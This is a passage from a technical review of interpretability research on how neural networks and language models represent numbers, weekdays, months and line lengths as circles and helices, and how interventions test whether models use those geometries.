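The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies. Its output depended on the MLP almost entirely through ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. The predicted cosines and sines of the sum explained 93–98% of the variance along these directions. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss (its prediction error), and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing.

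A one-direction mediator would describe this network poorly. The sums 2 and 5 modulo 7 have the same cosine, as Wednesday and Saturday do on the heptagon, and this is true at every frequency. Swapping a cosine between them therefore has no indirect effect, even though the network uses that cosine in every sum it computes.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza", that starts from the same circular embeddings. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average is

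cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. For 5 and 4 modulo 7 it is (−0.56, −0.70), at 231 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 463 degrees, or 103 after a full turn, which is the angle of 2.

The network still has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for that, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP can produce them easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for candidate c comes out at about

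|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor gives the pizza method a weakness that the clock method doesn't have. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Modulo 7, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but 5 and 1 are nearly so at frequency 1, where the factor is only 0.22. At frequency 2 it is 0.90. This is a second reason for a pizza network to use several circles.

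Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a one-layer transformer that added modulo 59 with its attention fixed to be the same everywhere. When they isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle left in the embeddings and 91% with three. A standard transformer got 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between a and b. They attribute this contrast to attention's ability to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. As they gradually strengthened attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

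A network may learn neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves that they left for future study.

Later work filled in the MLP's part. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains it as numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron in their main example took on one frequency and had its own phase, or starting angle. A single neuron's output mixes the right signal with terms that depend on its phase, but the phases spread evenly around the circle and most of these terms cancel. For a network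 with all frequencies and a squaring function in place of ReLU, they prove that the scores are, up to a constant factor,

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where p is the modulus and each square bracket is 1 if the equality holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, this gives 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for the candidates 1 and 3, and −1 for the rest. The two false peaks come from the same factor that weakens the pizza.

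They also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. The network still got every sum right with an absolute value or a square, but with no non-linear function its accuracy fell to 4%, about chance for addition modulo 23. This fits the pizza account, in which the network needs only the absolute value.

### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10 modulo 91. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie near one another on its circle, and only the right answer is in every set. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of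 the modulus, as their theory predicts. This unification is useful, but it depends on ignoring how the network combines a and b, which is where clocks and pizzas differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the difference between the clock and the pizza. They downloaded a trained clock and a trained pizza from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to MLP neurons that share a frequency. These inputs should lie on a ring in a clock and on a filled disc in a pizza. In both networks they formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Statistics from hundreds of other trained networks were also nearly the same with and without working attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

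This doesn't fit easily with the earlier finding that the standard transformer's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference between a and b, since a disc should make opposite pairs harder. Their proof also assumes that the input to each neuron is one wave in a plus one wave in b, which fits first-layer neurons well but not exactly. I don't consider the clock refuted, but we can no longer assume that a network with attention multiplies. Intervening on the sum can't show which method a network uses. Both methods end with the sum as an angle, so swapping the planes that store it should work in either case.

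Circles can also be hard to see. For modular multiplication, earlier studies had found a mix of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from arranging the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two numbers means adding their places in this list modulo 6. For example, counting from 0, the numbers 2 and 6 are in places 2 and 3, and their product, 12, equals 5 modulo 7, which is in place 5. With the numbers in an order of this kind, the network's embeddings again use only a few frequencies. Even for addition, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training does not force a neuron to settle on one frequency.

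### Numbers on a helix

In ordinary addition, each digit wraps around from 9 to 0, even though the total keeps growing. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that when a model trained on addition from scratch has to write a long answer in several tokens, each token is a sum modulo 1,000, and circles form. When the whole answer is a single token, whether circles form depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

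Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at three pretrained models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right and Llama 98%. Most of the analysis is on GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler. Its activations for different numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also contain a part that grows almost in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens, and modelled the activation for the number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

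a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This shape is called a generalised helix. Each of its periods gives different information about the answer. In 37 + 48, the period-10 angles are 252 and 288 degrees. They add up to 540, which is 180 after subtracting a full turn, so the last digit is 5. The period-100 angles add up to 306 degrees, which corresponds to 85. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so that angle gives the approximate answer and the shorter periods determine the exact digit.

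To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. They measured how much the logit of the right answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The table gives the rise at the best layer, and the results for the real activation and three rival fits. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most.

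| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial with nine terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

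For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the nine adjustable terms alone don't explain the result. But the helix does worse than plain principal components on division, multiplication and the small equation, which suggests that GPT-J's representation of numbers has further structure that it uses for these tasks.

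Most of what GPT-J uses to add lies outside the single direction of greatest variation, which tracks the size of the number from 0 to 99. Adding this direction to the circles raises the effect on addition only from 6.83 to 7.21. A search for one direction would still have found it, and it would have looked like a good linear feature.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14–18 build a helix for a + b, and those of layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, replacing the last token's activation with a nine-term helix for the sum worked better than using 27 principal components. About 1% of the neurons were enough for 80% of the prompts, and modelling those neurons' inputs with the same periods kept roughly three-quarters of the performance.

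They call this the clock algorithm, but their evidence does not fully support that name. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and the pizza algorithm would also produce a vector at the angle of the sum. The models may also use other methods in parallel. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models, and models that split numbers into single digits need a further method for carrying. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama uses these periods for months and weekdays as well as for plain sums.

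### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed example from a commercial model is about line breaking. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model has to predict where each line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten, so the model should start a new line. To predict this, the model needs the number of characters in the current line so far, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet written.

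They averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages, which form a long, twisting curve. The curve is open because the count doesn't wrap around to its starting value. Even so, sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible directions do. A linear map can therefore move points along the curve, much as a rotation moves points around a circle.

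An attention head compares two positions by multiplying each vector by a learned matrix and taking the dot product. For two points on a unit circle at angles x and y, the dot product is cos(x − y), which is largest when the angles match. If the matrices first rotate the point at x by an angle δ, the dot product becomes cos(x + δ − y), which is largest when y is ahead of x by δ. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this to detect the end of a line. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads shift the curve for the character count against a similar curve for the line width. The newline token stores the width, and a boundary head attends to that token most strongly when the count is slightly below the width, whatever the width is.

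One such head is not precise enough, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model uses several heads with different shifts, usually about three in a layer, and their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances that matter. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

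This calculation would not work if the model stored the count and the width as amounts along a single direction, because the dot product would multiply them. A count of 49 would give 2,450 with a width of 50 and 4,900 with a width of 100, so the head would respond more strongly when the end of the line was further away. Resolution would also be a problem. With 150 evenly spaced counts on a ray from zero, the longest vector would be 150 times the length of the shortest, and the rescaling steps inside a transformer remove much of the difference in length.

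A linear probe for the character count explained 98.5% of its variance after layer 1, and a researcher could easily have stopped there. But swapping only the value along the probe's direction would leave the other five coordinates at the old count. Gurnee and colleagues began with such probes and with activation patching, and made little progress. Groups of sparse dictionary features, each active over its own range of counts, later led them to the curve.

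Their interventions used the whole six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for a different count, at three early layers and the last two tokens, which changed whether the model broke the line. As with the weekday heptagon, intervening on a flat subspace is enough to change the value. But the curve explains how the attention heads can compare the count with the width, which the swap alone would not have revealed.

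Another test interfered with the attention heads that do the counting. Some of these heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs that Gurnee and colleagues tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

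Five important attention heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight line, and these contributions add up to a curve. Their combined output predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers. How the model arrives at one width from several earlier lines of text with different lengths remains unexplained. The detailed account also covers only one model, though T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features in open models, with activity that peaks at particular positions instead of rising steadily along the line.

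## Does a language model use the circles it contains?

GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, but it can't do arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it got eight right, about as many as it would get by guessing. The circle presumably comes from word statistics, and GPT-2 doesn't visibly use it for this task.

A model can therefore contain a circle without using it. "Using" a circle can mean that changing a point on it changes the model's answer, or that the model calculates by moving around it, as small networks trained on modular addition do. The first doesn't imply the second. Four groups have intervened on representations of weekdays and months in larger models, three of them mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement arises because they intervened at different tokens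 and layers.

### Changing the day in the question

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do much better than GPT-2. Mistral correctly completed 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. Llama correctly completed 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts. In both models, the activations on the token for the starting day or month form a circle at many layers.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the models read the day from this circle. They reduced the activations at a layer to their five main directions, then fitted a linear probe P that maps the reduced activations for day α to circle(α), that day's corner of the weekday heptagon.

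To turn a question about Monday into one about Friday, they left the prompt alone and replaced the activation on the "Monday" token with, in effect,

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(Friday) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, W projects onto the five directions, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point in the circle's plane back into a vector. The result is the average activation, shifted so that the probe maps it to the point for Friday, and it contains nothing from a real prompt about Friday.

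They ran 294 such swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how far the logit of the new right answer rose above that of the old one. In the early layers, the effect was almost as large as that of copying the whole activation from a real prompt about the other day or month, so two coordinates are apparently enough to specify the day or month. The circle swap also usually beat copying only the five main directions, but the comparison is uneven. The circle swap replaced the rest of the original activation with averages, while the five-direction swap left it in place, where it could still encode "Monday".

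A linear probe fitted in five dimensions also has a good deal of freedom to arrange the seven weekdays in a circle. A second test avoids this problem by using a weekday plane that Engels and colleagues had already found at layer 8 of Mistral. They found it by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), without using weekday labels. Intervening in that plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. (A lead of 2 logits makes one token about seven times as probable as another.) When they intervened at layer 6 instead, the same SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 left the two answers level.

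They also set the activation to points throughout the plane, up to twice the circle's radius from its centre. The pattern of Mistral's top answers suggested that it determines the day from the angle.

These interventions show that the models use the circle to identify the day in the question, but not how the models then add two days to it. A model that converted Friday to the number 5 and added 2 would respond to the swap just as well as one that rotated the circle.

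At the last token, where Mistral produces its answer, Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract from the model's activations everything that the starting day and the number of days each explain separately. The remainder at layer 25 formed a clear circle of answers, which they took as a hint that the late MLP layers use something like the clock or pizza algorithm. But a model that had found the answer in another way could also store it as a point on a circle.

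### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the answer circle in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They grouped the 49 prompts by correct answer, averaged the activations in each group, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in a 64-dimensional subspace.

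They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q is the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² )

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The outputs also form a loop in calendar order, because Llama puts most of its probability on one day and most of the rest on that day's neighbours.

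Distances along the activation curve correlated closely with distances along the output curve (0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months). Straight-line distances between activations correlated less closely with them (0.89 and 0.53). But both weekday curves are smooth fits through only seven averages, so the 0.99 mostly shows that the days are similarly spaced on both.

The interventions compare two ways of moving the activation from one day's average, h₀, to another's, h₁. Linear steering takes the straight line:

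h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Manifold steering moves along the fitted curve. If u₀ and u₁ are the two positions along the curve, and s is the function that turns a position into an activation, the path is

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 steps along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation", and near the middle of some paths unrelated tokens became more probable than any single day.

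In an ideal heptagon with one day at each corner, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies near the centre. If the model scored each day by its dot product with that day's corner, Tuesday and Wednesday would each score 0.20 at this midpoint, and Monday and Thursday 0.05, compared with 1 for a day at its own corner. When the scores for all the days are this low, other tokens can easily score higher.

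Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up each output's distance from the nearest point on the output curve, using a measure closely related to the Hellinger distance. Lower totals mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Correlation of distances: curve | Correlation of distances: straight line | Departure from natural outputs: curve | Departure from natural outputs: straight line |
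|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages from 10 to 100 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The set-up favours the curve in two ways. Linear steering replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, while manifold steering changed only the 64-dimensional part and left the rest of the prompt's activation alone. Some of the damage from linear steering may come from deleting that information rather than from following a straight path. The fitted curve also passes exactly through every day's average, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday must pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. A chain of short straight lines through the same averages might have worked as well, but Wurgaft and colleagues don't report trying one.

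Their reverse test is more persuasive. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The path they found bent towards the activation curve. Its fit to that curve (R²) was 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for the straight line. For ages it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24.

The same approach works with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned nouns to the cells of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring cells, from which the model can learn the layout. They fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predicted position up or down the grid but hardly left or right. Linear steering again produced jumps.

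The model has already done the sum by layer 28, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments manipulate the output directly and not an intermediate step. The experiments show that following a curve is a good way to change which day Llama is about to name, but they don't show how Llama computes that day.

### Llama adds in base ten

To answer "What month is six months after August?", a model could rotate August halfway around a circle of months. With January at 30 degrees, August is at 240, and adding 180 gives 420, which is 60 after a full turn, or February. The model could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the right answer, but they treat 2 and 14 differently. The two numbers are the same point on a twelve-month circle, but on a circle with a period of 10 they are at 72 and 144 degrees.

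Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method. They first used distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last token to look for where the model combines its inputs. They trained DAS separately for each task and variable, and tested it on unseen pairs of prompts. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in per cent, around the MLP of layer 18.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
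|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours on a 24-hour clock | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

Before this MLP, one can swap the starting month without changing the number of months to add. After it, the IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points, and one can swap the answer instead. The subspaces have eight dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for hours and plain sums, so none of them is just the two-dimensional plane of a circle. In plain addition, the two inputs are harder to separate, perhaps because the model has already begun to mix them.

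High IIA for the answer doesn't show whether layer 18 stores February or 14. To test this, Feucht and colleagues projected the activation from a question about months onto the two tasks' combined subspace and patched the result into a prompt such as "a + b =". If layer 18 stored a month, the model ought to output a month, or perhaps a number from 1 to 12. The swap never made Llama output a month. In over 60% of cases it gave the full sum, counting those where it added a spurious 100 and wrote 114 for 14. Questions with sums of 3 and 15, which both have the answer March, produced different numbers.

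The swap revealed the correct sum in 63% of the cases where Llama had answered a question about months incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October". In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Swaps in the other direction also worked. Placing the activation from "6 + 8 =" in a question about months tends to produce "February". Accuracy was at least 40% for months, weekdays and hours, and was close to the model's normal accuracy for months.

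The pattern of errors fits this account. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but 55% correctly when the sum was larger and the answer wrapped past December. On a twelve-month circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other, so wrapping alone should not make a question harder. The wrapping questions also involve larger numbers, which may make them harder for other reasons, but accuracy had already fallen to 68% for sums from 13 to 24.

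#### The addition neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. They selected the 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP (about 0.2% of its neurons) whose output vectors overlapped most with the DAS subspace for sums, choosing the cut-off by eye. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, after two interventions. For the first three tasks, the table covers amounts up to one full cycle.

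| Task | No change | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in that MLP set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Plain addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks. But the model still does far better than guessing without them, so other layers must also contribute.

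The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. For questions about hours, in 17 of the 28 neurons one weighted sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. These neurons can therefore multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, as the clock method requires. The outputs within a group add up to a vector pointing at the angle of the sum for that period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and setting just those two to zero shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

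So in these tasks, Llama adds using the circles of ordinary decimal numbers, and it doesn't appear to use the circles of twelve months or seven days.

Feucht and colleagues also steered the model through these decimal circles. They trained probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on plain addition, and used them to write a new sum n′ into questions about months, weekdays and hours. For each period T, they set the two coordinates to

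10 r (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

where r is the distance from the centre in the original activation. The average output then moved to the intended target in all the tasks. That probes trained only on sums work on months is good evidence for a shared mechanism. The factor of 10 is a weakness, because it pushes the activation ten times further out than the model itself does. The results for individual prompts were also uneven. Steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets, and steering "three months after January" largely failed. As Feucht and colleagues acknowledge, these coordinates alone don't fully override the rest of the calculation.

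#### Two weak points

Feucht and colleagues also report that the circle of answers is missing where the addition happens. Using the same kind of circular probe as Engels and colleagues, they found the circle at the token for the starting day or month throughout the model. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22–25, although the answer can already be swapped after layer 18. But the probe searched only the five main directions. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues couldn't see the answer circle in the main directions either, and had to subtract the effects of the two inputs to find it. The probe could have missed a faint circle at layer 18 of Llama for the same reason. The swaps between months and sums are stronger evidence, because they show that the model represents 3 and 15 differently.

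The account also fits weekdays less well than months. Swaps between weekdays and sums gave results that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best when Saturday was counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days, although the 28 neurons clearly matter for the task. This is awkward because the other three studies rely mainly on weekdays.

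### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A curve fitted through the weekdays also has points between them, such as halfway between Monday and Tuesday. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether these points represent anything in a model, and concludes that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

They fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, but at the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation around the curve at layer 2 by adding a difference:

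x = a + σ(u) − c

Here a is the original activation, c is the average for the day in the sentence, and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve. They measured the effects in the output and in the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

Moving the point made little difference near each weekday and a large difference between weekdays, so the effects came in steps. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 instead, close to the output, produced a much smoother change.

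They also measured sensitivity directly, by computing a matrix of how fast each coordinate at layer 28 changes with each coordinate at layer 2. The overall size of this matrix has seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday, and each minimum extends inwards and outwards from the ring like a spoke. Earlier experiments had found that small changes affect models less around natural activations than around artificial ones, so the minima suggest that only the seven days are natural states.

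This pattern is stronger for changes along the ring than for changes in all directions together. Along the ring, Llama-3.1-8B was 3.71 times as sensitive between the days as at them, Mistral 6.68 times and GPT-2 XL 1.34 times. For all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The steps are therefore large where the movement turns one day into the next, but there is much weaker evidence that the points in between are unnatural more generally.

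Part of the pattern could come from the output vocabulary, which has words for the seven days but not for the points between them. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday words from the output, the pattern weakened substantially, but seven peaks remained. They note that nobody knows what causes these regions of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark natural activations.

#### The time of day

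The main evidence for a continuous ring was that "very early" and "very late" shift Mistral's weekday activations towards the neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama with exact times, such as "It was 23:00 on Monday." But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. The weekday plane contained only 0.2% of the variation due to the hour.

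They then tested the effect on behaviour with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model has to complete with an hour. They moved the activation on the weekday token up to halfway towards the next or previous day. If the ring stored the time of day, this should have shifted the predicted hour, but the hour changed by less than 0.02, or about a minute. A step of the same length off the ring, along the average difference between late and early prompts, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A random step had almost no effect.

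The clearest result in the dispute is that Llama represents the time of day somewhere other than the weekday circle and uses it to predict hours. The original observation in Mistral was correct, but it only showed where activations lie, and no intervention tested whether the model uses the shift.

#### Uncertainty about the day

Points between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly they favoured one day. As the prompts became more balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of the angle between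 neighbouring days.

This is hardly surprising for days two apart. Tuesday is halfway around the ring from Monday to Wednesday, so a model that stored doubt this way would confuse "Monday or Wednesday" with "Tuesday". The ring could sensibly store doubt only between neighbouring days, and their spokes were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues also took their readings at the closing full stop, and they found that in ordinary web text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday.

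#### Ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues' last test used web-page excerpts ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, compared with a gap of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with every other weekday and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven clear clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them around the ring.

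This shows that context rarely moves a weekday towards its neighbour. But every excerpt ended in one of seven words, each a single token with its own starting vector, so we would expect seven clusters at that token. Other words may well lie between them. In the SAE features of Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Nobody has tested whether Mistral uses those positions, and they may only reflect which words tend to appear near each other in text. Still, words like these are the obvious candidates for meaningful points between the days and months, and the web-text test excluded them.

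### How far do the results fit together?

The table shows where each group intervened and what the circle stands for at that point.

| Study | Token and layer | What the circle stands for there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Starting day or month, early layers | Part of the question | Moving the point changes the answer |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weekday in a sentence, layer 2 | The day just mentioned | The model responds in seven steps |
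| Feucht and colleagues | Last token, layer 18 | No month or weekday circle found | The model computes a sum in base ten |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Last token, layer 28 | The answer | Moving along the curve changes the answer smoothly |

For Llama-3.1-8B, these results can describe successive stages of one process. The model stores the starting month on a circle at the month's own token and copies it to the last token by about layer 18. At that last token, it adds in base ten, and some layers later it arranges the answers in a circle again. Gupta and colleagues found matching layer limits when they steered the model on weekday arithmetic. Steering the starting day gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onward. Steering at the last token never worked before layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

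The disagreement over whether changes are smooth or step-like also comes mostly from where in the model the intervention is made. Gupta and colleagues found step-like changes when they intervened on the starting day at layer 2, and smooth changes when they intervened on the answer at layer 28. They used the same arithmetic questions as Wurgaft and colleagues, so the difference in prompts can't be the explanation. Near the output, an activation between Thursday and Friday translates fairly directly into some probability for each. After layer 2, more than two dozen layers remain, and they can push an ambiguous activation towards one day or the other.

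The points between answers at layer 28 are not necessarily artificial. A model that is uncertain between Thursday and Friday has to represent that uncertainty in its last few layers, and a point between the two answers could do so. However, Wurgaft and colleagues worked with averages, and none of the four groups checked how often single activations at that position fall between two answers. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues found that less certain answers formed separate rings, stacked into a rough cylinder. As in the prompts about flights, the amount of uncertainty seems to have its own dimension.

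There is no disagreement that the circles are present. There is also good evidence that changing them, at either the starting day or the answer, changes the model's behaviour. But the evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is against the stronger claim that the model adds by moving around the circle of days or months, more clearly for months than for weekdays.

How Mistral adds is less certain. The suggestion that it uses a clock or pizza algorithm rests on the shape of its late activations, and Llama has a similar late circle that it apparently didn't use to add. Mistral's mistakes provide little further evidence, since 13 of its 18 wrong answers on weekdays were one day early, which either method could produce. Swapping activations between weekday questions and plain sums in Mistral would be a direct test. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how Llama turns 14 into February, and the circle could play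 a part in that step. They also tested only forward addition, so Llama may handle questions such as "four months before July" differently.

The results for weekdays may not carry over to continuous quantities. There are only seven days, and a model rarely needs to represent a value between two of them. Gupta and colleagues make this point and suggest colour as a better test. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an intermediate case, since it takes only whole-number values but has many of them, and attention heads use the curve's shape.

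Wurgaft and colleagues tested a continuous case, though not in a language model. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives out of a valley, and fitted a curve to its activations for different positions of the car. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination. For the curve, they report a correlation of 0.99 between distances in activations and distances in outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But they calculated those outputs from the activations' distances to points on the same curve, so the high correlation is partly a result of the method. The predicted frames are better evidence that the network represents intermediate car positions along the curve.

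In experiments on weekdays, the safest intervention is to swap one real day for another across the whole subspace that carries the day at that token and layer. Setting the activation halfway between two days at an early layer is likely to produce either one of those days or a state the model never otherwise enters.

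## What do sparse autoencoders do to a curved feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reproduce a circular feature almost perfectly, because sums of its dictionary directions can reach any point in a plane. It usually does so by dividing the circle among many directions, each active on a short arc. If the circle represents the days of the week, a researcher who reads the dictionary one entry at a time finds a feature for Monday and another for Tuesday, but nothing that looks like a circle.

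### Four ways to write a circle

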